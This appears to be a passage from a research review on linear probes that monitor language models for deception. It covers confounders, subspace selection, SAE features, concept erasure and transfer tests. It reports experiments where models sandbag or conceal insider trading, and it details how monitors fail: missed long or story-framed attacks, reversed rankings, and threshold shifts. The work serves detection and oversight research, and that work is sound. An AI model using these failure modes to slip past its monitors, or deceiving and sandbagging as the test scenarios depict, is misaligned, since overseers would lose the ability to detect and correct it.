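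Adding training examples can make a probe worse if important kinds of example are still missing. When the prompt described only the concept, the AUROC from instruction data written by Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. The AUROC from the other three writers' data rose as examples were added, but never exceeded 0.789.

Checkervarty didn't study deception, and the ordering is based on three concepts. Natarajan and colleagues found uneven transfer, which suggests that deception is closer to instruction following than to high-stakes situations. If so, a few dozen examples each of many kinds of lie should be more useful than thousands of examples of one kind. The estimate of *R* can't help with kinds of lie the developer didn't think to include.

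### The features that nobody varies

Marks's objection applies to all of these datasets. Nobody can vary every feature that a model represents, and any feature that stays constant in training can still cause a probe to make errors through its XOR with deception.

Varying the background features independently of the label also varies their combinations. If a developer sets 20 features by coin toss in each of 300 conversations, the chance that any of the million or so XORs of those features stays constant throughout is negligible.

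Randomizing 20 features in the training data does not prevent a probe from tracking another feature that still correlates with the label. The role-play data of von Klinski and colleagues contains only single-turn conversations, although models often drift into a character over many turns. Natarajan and colleagues worked only in English. Even in *Telling FIBS*, only 5.5% of the examples include any reasoning by the model before its answer, and most settings are artificial.

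## Can a probe be restricted to the part of the activations that transfers?

Varying the training data helps only with features the developer thinks to vary. Another option is to keep the training data and restrict the probe to some of the dimensions in which activations vary. In the English-only example, a probe restricted to the deception direction works equally well on French, while one restricted to the XOR direction gets every French answer wrong. Both fit the training labels, so the developer needs another way to choose between them.

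### Principal components

The developer first needs a set of dimensions to choose from. Principal component analysis computes one without using the labels. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first 100 components preserve as much of the variation as any 100 directions can. Components are a better choice than single entries of the activation vector, because many features are spread over a large number of entries.

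Components can separate two features that vary independently and differ in salience, but features that always vary together end up in the same component. In the English-only data, every deceptive answer is at (*s*, *t*) and every honest one is at (−*s*, −*t*), so the only component points along (*s*, *t*) and mixes deception with the XOR, and selecting components cannot separate them. Including French conversations, even unlabelled ones, when computing the components would help because deception and the XOR would then vary independently.

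### Searching with labels from the target

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for components on which a deception probe transfers to new settings. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged its layer 15 activations over each response. Their source data were role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie, with 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses. They standardized the activations, kept the first 100 components of the source data, and tested on three existing datasets:

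- In insider trading reports, the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- In insider trading confirmations, the model has already hidden this, and a follow-up question asks it to confirm that it used none.
- In sandbagging, instructions tell the model to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others.

A probe trained on role-play using all dimensions had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports, 0.874 on confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each target's own labels, using only the 100 components, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The components therefore contain the information needed to classify each target, but the role-play probe learned the wrong direction within them.

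Yoo and Skapars then ran a greedy search, starting with no components. At each step, they tried adding each remaining component, retrained the probe on the role-play data, and kept the addition that most improved AUROC on the target. They stopped when no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. They ran the search on four fifths of the target data and tested the result on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. The search selected an average of 15 components for reports, 8 for confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. AUROC rose to 0.929 on reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of the probes trained on the targets.

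Simpler rules found worse sets of components than the search did. Taking the same number of highest-variance components matched the search only on confirmations. Taking the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe did about as well as using all dimensions. Taking the components with the largest weights in a target-trained probe worked well on reports but scored below 0.5 on sandbagging.

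The last result looks odd, because these components separate honest from deceptive sandbagging best. The likely explanation is that the ranking uses only the size of each weight, while the final probe takes its signs from role-play. Suppose there are four components, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the probe's weights stay the same when other components are dropped:

| Component | Weight learned on role-play | Deceptive minus honest mean on the target | Contribution to the gap in scores |
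|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 1 | −2 | −2 |

Using all four gives an AUROC of 0.61 on the target. The two with the largest role-play weights, A and B, give 0.65. The two that differ most on the target, C and D, give 0.40, because D has the wrong sign. A greedy search picks B and C, which give 0.87.

Yoo and Skapars call the greedy result an upper bound because the search uses target labels, which would be unavailable in a fair test of transfer. The bound is only approximate, since a greedy search can miss better sets. A developer who had those labels would do slightly better by training on them directly, so the search is mainly useful for diagnosis.

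Even as a diagnosis, the search is weaker evidence for a transferable subspace than it seems. If the role-play weights had random signs, about half of the 100 components would still have the correct sign for a given target, and the search could pick a dozen good ones from that half. Testing on held-out target data doesn't guard against this, because the same signs are correct on that data too.

The selected components also differ from target to target. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, five components appeared on two of the three lists and none appeared on all three. Random lists of the same lengths would have about four components in common. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much the role-play training contributes, but Yoo and Skapars don't report doing this.

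Ying and colleagues have better evidence that some directions are shared. They applied iterative nullspace projection to all their kinds of truth and lying together, and the first five directions all worked well on every kind. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After they removed the shared directions, the remaining ones still classified their own kind of data well but were near chance on the others. However, they needed labelled examples of every kind to find the shared directions.

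### Choosing components by their descriptions

Developers often have no labelled examples of the deception a monitor will face, so Yoo and Skapars tried to choose components without them. For each of the 100 components, they gave the language model GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception in other settings. They instructed it to give low ratings to components that tracked surface cues or task-specific phrasing. No component received a rating above 6, and 19 received a 6 in both of two runs.

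Restricting the role-play probe to those 19 components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports, closing 78% of the gap to the greedy result. On sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. Most methods did about equally well on confirmations, so that dataset was uninformative. Probes restricted to the 19 highest-variance components did much worse on reports and sandbagging, and probes restricted to the 81 rejected components did worse on all three datasets.

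These controls don't establish that the descriptions made the difference. The role-play probe relies heavily on high-variance components, with 10 of its top 15 coming from the first 12, and dropping some of them might help regardless of their descriptions. The selection left out four of the probe's top five components because only one received the highest rating, but 19 components drawn at random would also leave out about four. Yoo and Skapars don't report a comparison with random sets of 19, which would settle this.

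The ratings look unreliable. GPT-5-mini described components 4, 7 and 8 similarly, as contrasts between denying something and admitting it, but rated them 6, 3 and 4. It described component 9 as medical leave versus project status and rated it 3, although the greedy search chose that component for reports and for sandbagging. The descriptions may miss what makes a component useful, or the search may have chosen component 9 by luck.

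The study covers one layer of one model and one source dataset. Yoo and Skapars also didn't remove the components while the model was running to check whether their descriptions are accurate. A monitor can work without that evidence, so it is a bigger practical problem that the gains differed between reports and sandbagging. A developer can't tell which result to expect without some labelled target examples.

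### Sparse autoencoder features

A component can still combine several concepts, and the number of components cannot exceed the number of dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to avoid both limits. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The weights are called latents, and ideally each one stands for a single concept. If deception and its confounders had separate latents, a probe could use the deception latent and ignore the others.

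In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents make better inputs for probes than the original activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and used the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The five competing methods, which included L2-regularized logistic regression and regression on principal components, used the original activations.

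To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they simulated a practitioner who picks the best method for each task on validation data. They compared test results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also gave no average improvement when training data were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

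The most relevant test for monitors used eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example through translation. SAE probes often transferred worse than ordinary logistic regression. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. A latent with an accurate English description can therefore be the wrong choice for another language.

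Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model choose latents by their descriptions. On two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant of eight latents improved AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that the third task needed all eight. Some descriptions were wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

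Other studies had found an advantage for SAE probes, and the disagreement comes partly from which methods they compared. When SAE probes combined latents from all tokens and the baseline probes read only the last token, SAE probes outperformed the baselines on 19.6% of tasks. Adding a baseline that also reads all tokens cut this to 8.7%. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) agrees that the choice of baseline mattered but notes that the studies also differ in their classifiers and selected features, so their results may not conflict.

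In a direct reply, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the idea of sparse features is sound but that SAEs learn poor dictionaries. The paper tests methods on artificial data with known features, using combinations of features withheld from training. A method that had the true dictionary and solved for each input's features separately was about 97% accurate, even with 10,000 features. The same method did little better than the SAE when it used the SAE's dictionary. With a dictionary learned by an older algorithm, the method beat linear probes by 92% to 83% with up to 500 features but fell behind with more.

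On eight text classification tasks with real activations from Gemma-2-2B, their method averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for probes on the original activations and 94.6% for SAE probes. The gain over ordinary probes is tiny, and the test data resembled the training data, so these results don't show whether the method transfers better. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) did test transfer. Its new training method made SAE probes more robust, but probes on the original activations still did better. In image models, however, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features transferred better than the original ones.

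Deception probes perform about equally badly on the original activations and on SAE features. Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on both from Gemma-2-27B and tested them on the same four kinds of lie as before. AUROC ranged from 0.35 to 0.67 with the original activations and from 0.31 to 0.67 with SAE features. They also tried restricting the probe to the two-dimensional subspace of truth and polarity, which had helped Bürger and colleagues. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at two thirds of the model's depth, this raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.61 on denials of knowing the user's gender and lowered it from 0.84 to 0.80 on lies about the model itself. The other two scores barely changed, so a subspace that helps with one kind of lie may not help with another.

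### Erasing a known confounder

A developer who knows the confounder can remove it instead of searching for the directions to keep. *LEACE* does this by equalizing the mean activations with and without the confounder, but the confounder's XORs with other features can remain readable, as they did in Marks's centring experiment.

Suppose deception lies on the first axis with salience *s*, its XOR with French on the second with salience *t*, and French itself on the third with salience *u*. Switching from English to French changes a deceptive answer's activation by (0, −2*t*, 2*u*) and an honest answer's by (0, 2*t*, 2*u*). If deceptive and honest answers are equally common in both languages, the average change is (0, 0, 2*u*), so *LEACE* removes only the third axis. A probe trained on the English answers still uses both the deception and XOR axes, and it fails on French if *t* is larger than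 *s*.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class log-linear classifier trained on the erased activations can't reveal the erased concept. A monitor can meet this guarantee and still be inaccurate. For example, if a monitor flags the deceptive half of the English answers and the honest half of the French ones, its alarms don't reveal the language, but it is wrong about every French answer.

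He and colleagues propose a variant that removes the confounder separately within each class. Here it would remove both (0, −2*t*, 2*u*) and (0, 2*t*, 2*u*). These two changes span the second and third axes, so only deception remains and the probe transfers. Fitting this variant requires labelled deceptive and honest answers in both languages. A developer who has enough of them could add them to the training data instead.

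Another drawback of erasure is that it weakens the probe when the confounder and the target are correlated. In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing the tube with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while their variant of LEACE kept it at 0.865. The variant can't help when the correlation is perfect, because it needs examples with and without the confounder in each class. If the deceptive answers are exactly those where the model was told to lie, erasing "told to lie" with LEACE also makes the mean activations of deceptive and honest answers equal, so a linear probe can't learn to tell them apart.

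## Which tests show what a probe has learned?

A probe's weights don't reveal whether it tracks deception or a confounder, so a developer has to find out by testing it. The available tests rule out different explanations:

| Test | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the same dataset | The probe did more than memorize its training examples | There was too little data, or the signal is weak at that layer or token |
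| A new dataset for the same behaviour | The probe doesn't depend on quirks of the first dataset | It depends on something that differs between the datasets |
| Examples where a named confounder opposes the label | The behaviour outweighs that confounder in the score | The confounder outweighs the behaviour |
| The same content in another form | That change of form doesn't matter | The form affects the score, or the rule for combining tokens breaks down |
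| Changing the activations along the probe's direction | The model's output depends on that direction | The model doesn't use the direction, or the change was of the wrong kind |

### Held-out examples and new datasets

A probe that detects orders to lie passes a test on held-out examples as easily as one that detects lies, because those examples contain the same confounders as the training examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from benign prompts, and the probes classified more than 98% of held-out prompts correctly. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually exceeded 95% on the same data. The probes could therefore have scored well without detecting harmful intent, though this doesn't prove that they relied on vocabulary.

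The same probes did badly on new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 94.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, but only 15.2% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 7.5% of those in HarmBench. Each dataset contains a single class and the threshold was fixed, so we can't tell from these figures whether the probe failed to rank malicious prompts above harmless ones or only the threshold was wrong.

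In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and tested probes on each dataset after training them on the other 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.912 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. Some of it may be an artefact, because the left-out AUROC pools scores from many separately trained probes into one ranking. The probes may also have learned features that identify the dataset. Eleven of the datasets contain only one class, so for their prompts such features also predict the label, and a linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activations 89% of the time.

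Training on many datasets seems to help. Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench without training on it, while the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on a single malicious dataset caught 15% to 42% on the same model. Fomin's results still varied widely across datasets and models. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught only 42.8% of HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of attacks from the InjecAgent dataset, but the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

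When a probe fails on a new dataset, the failure doesn't show which confounder caused it. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best revealed which dataset a prompt came from. If those directions alone caused the failures, accuracy on unseen datasets should have risen, but it fell by an average of 1.75 points. The effect varied widely, from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset to a loss of 34.4 on another.

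Sometimes a probe fails on new data only because the scale of the activations has changed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests for this by standardizing each new set of lies once with the means and standard deviations of the training data and once with those of the new set. If the probe does much better the second way, the change of scale explains part of the failure. The first result is the relevant one for a working monitor, because it has no complete new dataset from which to compute these statistics.

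### A test across three deception datasets

In 2026 one researcher ran the new-dataset test on deception, using role-play, insider trading and sandbagging data of the kind Yoo and Skapars used. For each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained one logistic regression probe per dataset and tested it on the other two. Each probe used activations from about a quarter of the model's depth, averaged over the whole response.

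On held-out examples from the training dataset, mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 transfers to another dataset, the mean was 0.468. Transfer from role-play to sandbagging was worst, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 across the five models. Excluding those five results, the mean is still only about 0.52.

Shortcuts may partly explain the high scores within a dataset. Probes trained on sandbagging data scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging examples, even for the 1-billion-parameter model. The questions came from different benchmarks, and a question's benchmark alone predicted the sandbagging label with an AUROC of 0.946.

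The study has important limits. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses, and the small models only read them, so the probes could not have detected a small model's own decision to deceive. The role-play data had only 84 honest examples, and a preliminary check on role-play data reached an AUROC of 0.9365, just below the 0.94 threshold set in advance. The reversal also depends on the set-up. Yoo and Skapars, who read a deeper layer, got an AUROC of 0.606 for the transfer from role-play to sandbagging on Llama-3.1-8B, while this study got 0.157 on the same model.

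### What an AUROC far below 0.5 means

An AUROC of 0.157 means that a random honest response outscores a random deceptive one 84% of the time. Chance can't explain this, because even the smallest of the five reversals is about 14 standard errors below 0.5. The score must therefore track something that occurs with deception in the role-play data and with honesty in the sandbagging data, but the study doesn't identify it.

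As Jayabahu points out, a low AUROC can't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, because reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*. Reversing the five sandbagging results gives 0.73 to 0.84, so the activations still hold information that separates honest from deceptive responses.

Reversing the probe's sign is not a practical repair, however. The developer needs labelled examples from the new setting to know that the ranking is backwards, and the reversed probe would then fail on role-play. If a monitor sees both kinds of conversation, its correct and reversed rankings can cancel out to an AUROC near 0.5, the score expected from random ranking. Separate results for each kind of conversation would show that the probe ranks one correctly and the other backwards.

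A change in AUROC between two settings can also come from the probe rather than the model. In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 across 14 versions of the system prompt when each version had its own probe. A single probe, trained once and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same versions. The low scores from the separate probes could therefore be mistaken for evidence that some prompts made the model conceal the truth. But an unchanged probe can also mislead. When the model had to infer the secret bit instead of reading it in the prompt, one such probe fell to 0.282, although newly trained probes reached 1.000.

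### When the wording opposes the label

A developer who suspects a confounder can test for it with examples where relying on it would give the wrong answer, as von Klinski and colleagues did for likelihood, persona belief and compliance. Wang and colleagues did the same for the wording of malicious prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

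GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts to remove the instruction-like wording. The probes classified 83% to 100% of the rephrased prompts as benign, which suggests that the wording had caused many of the false alarms. Because this second test covered only harmless prompts, a probe that classified every unfamiliar prompt as benign would also pass it. The poor detection rates on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest that these probes often classified unfamiliar prompts as benign.

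When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to use this ability by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify the request and applying the probe at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where AUROC was already high. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the probe was not just picking up attack vocabulary in the instruction.

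Their results also show that an average can hide a failure. An instruction merely to read the message carefully changed Llama's average AUROC by less than half a point, but it lowered AUROC on one dataset from 0.83 to 0.63. Gains on other datasets offset that drop.

### Changing the answer's form

The researcher who found the reversed sandbagging scores suspected that the response format was the cause, because role-play responses are free dialogue and sandbagging responses are structured multiple-choice answers. A follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B therefore replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer and kept the original label. It compared two probes trained on role-play, one that averaged activations over the whole response and one that averaged them over its last four tokens.

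| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same change of form helped one probe and hurt the other. The effects on the two probes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), or by 0.395 after the researcher corrected a mistake in how the training responses were split. The choice of which tokens a probe averages can therefore decide the result, and a report that gives only the probe's layer and AUROC omits it.

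The experiment doesn't show that formatting caused the original reversal. Using the fixed sentence removed the model's reasoning as well as the format, and both probes still ranked honest responses higher. In exploratory tests, removing only the formatting tags made little difference. The main result also comes from a single model, and on Gemma-2-9B the fixed sentence hardly changed the AUROC of the probe that averaged the whole response.

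### Longer inputs and more turns

The clearest evidence about prompt length comes from Google DeepMind's work on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly on short prompts. They then hid other attack requests before, after or among the contents of code repositories. They built harmless prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

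As noted earlier, averaging token scores can hide a short attack, while taking the highest one risks more false alarms. If 500 tokens of an attack score +10 each and 899,500 tokens of code score −1 each, the mean is −0.994, almost the same as for code alone. The results show both problems:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
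|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights must add up to 1, so a million tokens of code can dilute the weight on an attack. MultiMax has several scoring heads and adds up the highest token score from each. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

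The first two rows are the most informative about direction. Kramár and colleagues trained the weights of both linear probes in the same way and varied only the rule for combining token scores. Switching to a moving average cut the share of missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the direction can't have been the main problem. A probe that fails when the input length changes therefore hasn't necessarily learned a confounder. However, the moving-average probe also flagged 75% of a small set of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

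The attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better than the rolling attention probe, but its training cost 22 times as much. The weighted average of all the errors was 6.18% for the linear mean probe, 2.64% for the rolling attention probe, 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts, and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the requests itself. Choosing the best of 100 random starting points typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, much less than the 3.9-point gap between the best design and the linear mean design.

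No probe design handled every shift. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the rolling attention probe missed 42.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The linear probes also did worse than they could have, because the training set-up suited larger probes. On other datasets, that set-up gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression. But the set-up can't explain why the attention probe missed so many long attacks.

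### Changing the activations

The last kind of test changes the activations along the probe's direction and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari and colleagues removed a truth direction from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and the model's behaviour flipped on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 random sparse autoencoder features flipped only 0.7%. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction flipped 6.8%, and removing 16 that were both close to it and influential on the model's output flipped 12.1%. The model therefore uses something along this direction, but mostly not the features closest to it.

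A probe could pass this test by tracking a confounder instead of the intended feature. For example, an instruction to lie also affects a model's answers, so a probe that detects the instruction could pass.

A failed steering test is also hard to interpret. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) adds a probe's direction to the activations at a single point in the model. It argues that a null result shows only that a direction good for reading a feature may be poor for changing it, and that steering may still be possible. The result also depends on the kind of change made. In the medical models studied in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), adding a fixed direction failed to correct errors, but erasing the same kind of signal lowered performance by 3.6 points. The signal was evidently connected to the models' performance.

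The better monitor can even have the weaker effect on the model's answers. In one version of Jayabahu's game, the researcher pushed the model along each of two probe directions while it was answering rivals. When the secret bit was 1, the direction from a probe trained on both allies and rivals moved the share of truthful answers between 0.365 and 0.524. The direction from a probe trained only on allies moved it between 0.161 and 0.929, although that probe was worse at reading the truth. Choosing a monitor by how strongly it steers the model would therefore have meant choosing the wrong probe. Interventions are better suited to questions about how the model works.

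### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

All the AUROCs in these tests ignore the threshold, which a working monitor can't do. Suppose honest conversations have scores with mean 0 and deceptive ones have scores with mean 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. AUROC is 0.98. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, so that 1% of honest conversations in the validation data set off the alarm. The monitor then runs on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are deceptive. If the new setting moves every score up or down by the same amount, AUROC stays at 0.98, but the alarms change:

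| Scores in the new setting | Deceptive conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in validation | 75 | 999 | 7% |
| All higher by 1 | 95 | about 9,200 | 1% |
| All lower by 1 | 37 | about 44 | 46% |

Even with a perfectly set threshold, only one alarm in 14 comes from a deceptive conversation, because honest conversations are much more common. After the upward shift, about one in 100 does. After the downward shift, the monitor misses 63 of the 100 deceptive conversations, although the change looks like an improvement to anyone reviewing the alarms.

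Real shifts can be larger. Fomin used the same threshold for every dataset left out of training. The monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary questions and requests, and 17.4% of Enron's emails. Someone who set a threshold using prompts like Dolly's and then used the monitor on email could get 43 times as many false alarms as expected.

The threshold also depends on how the developer weighs false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on validation data that they deliberately made different from the test data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. With an earlier weight of 1 for missed attacks, the rolling attention design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 69.6% of the attacks rewritten as stories.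 With the weight of 5, it flagged 0.7% and missed 42.5%.

Two probes that rank examples equally well can also perform differently at a strict threshold. David and Fomin found that naming the classes "malicious" and "benign" in their added instruction gave no better AUROC than "A" and "B", but improved detection when they allowed only 1% false alarms. They caution that a measurement at a single threshold is noisy.

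An operator can often set the false alarm rate without labels. If only one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, nearly all recent traffic is honest, so a threshold that flags the highest-scoring 1% of traffic will flag close to 1% of honest conversations. Estimating the share of deceptive conversations the monitor catches is much harder, because it requires labelled examples of deception from the setting where the monitor will run.

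## Do probes trained on simple lies detect deception in realistic scenarios?

Labelled examples of real deception are scarce, so researchers invent scenarios that give a model a reason to deceive, and test whether a probe trained on much simpler lies can detect the deception. The results range from nearly perfect to far worse than chance.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known positive result. The researchers trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using either of two datasets. One paired factual statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on the model's own responses in more realistic situations. In some, the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperformed on safety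 evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

Probes of the same design did much worse on a smaller model. Natarajan and colleagues trained one on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets. AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince the user of something false, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to deny a fact it knows. Model capability probably explains part of the difference. Cooney and colleagues tested the design on 31 models with a wide range of prompts that induce lying. Balanced accuracy tended to be higher on more capable models, and ranged from 0.64 on Qwen3-4B to 0.95 on models such as Gemma 4 31B. It was 0.77 on Gemma-2-9B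 and 0.84 on Llama-3.3-70B.

### What a 1% false alarm rate leaves out

The 1% false alarm rate applies to ordinary chat unrelated to deception. The probe scored these chat responses far lower than honest responses in the test scenarios, so it may partly detect text about deception. A threshold that rarely flags recipes could therefore flag many honest reports from an AI trader. Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flags completely honest responses. In their tests, the standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

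The share of deception caught also depends on how the researchers set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method and could reproduce the reported performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. They give that performance as at least 96% of deception caught at 1% false alarms. The method scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-play responses, down from 96%. They give a corrected rate only for role-play, so the effect on insider trading and sandbagging is unknown. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold.

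The direction of the change is surprising because single-token scores vary more than averages, so pooling them would normally raise the threshold and catch less deception. Here the pooled threshold must have been too low, which can happen if short responses have high scores. For example, suppose 97 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and three have 5 tokens each, all scoring 4. Only 15 of the 19,415 tokens score above 0, so the pooled threshold is 0, and the monitor flags three responses in 100 instead of one.

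### Lies with other motives and subjects

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies by open-weight models. The lies vary in the model's reason for lying and in the subject of the belief they contradict. In some datasets, a prompt tells the model to lie about a fact or about itself. In others, the model isn't told to lie, but when a user mentions a harmful purpose, it picks a wrong answer to a question it can answer or denies having hazardous knowledge.

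According to Cooney and colleagues, the benchmark's creators found balanced accuracy near chance in many of these settings. The result held for probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and for a method that asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the probabilities of its answers. Detectors had particular trouble when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. Moustafa and colleagues point out that one probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on denials of hazardous knowledge by Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in the original positive result.

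*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* measures how well probes trained on one part of the benchmark transfer to others. It trains small neural-network probes on cases where a system prompt told the model to lie about simple facts. With the most data and access to activations at several depths, AUROC averaged 0.99 on new examples of the same kind and 0.67 on other kinds. On Llama, transfer was best for the game of convincing the user, where AUROC was 0.18 lower than on the training kind. It was worst for wrong answers under harm pressure, at 0.49. The game's prompts can also tell the model to lie, so the probe may partly detect the instruction to lie.

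More training data of the same kind didn't help probes detect other kinds of lie. AUROC on those stayed level up to about 560 transcripts and then usually declined slightly, while AUROC on the training kind kept rising. The paper suggests that the extra data fitted the probe more closely to its training setting. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC on other kinds by 0.030 on average, a small part of the gap.

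Moustafa and colleagues tested whether other types of probe would transfer better. One adds products of pairs of activation entries to the linear score. For another, they asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?", inserted the answer "No" and read the activations at the last token. The table gives AUROCs for probes about two thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The probe in the last column also uses the follow-up question, but it was trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

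| Test set | Linear | With products | Follow-up question | Trained on the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers in harmful contexts | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

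A probe with products can represent a direction that reverses with the context, but it can't learn when to reverse it if the training data contain only one of the contexts. On Gemma-2-27B, adding products raised AUROC on denials of hazardous knowledge from 0.35 to 0.54, which is about chance.

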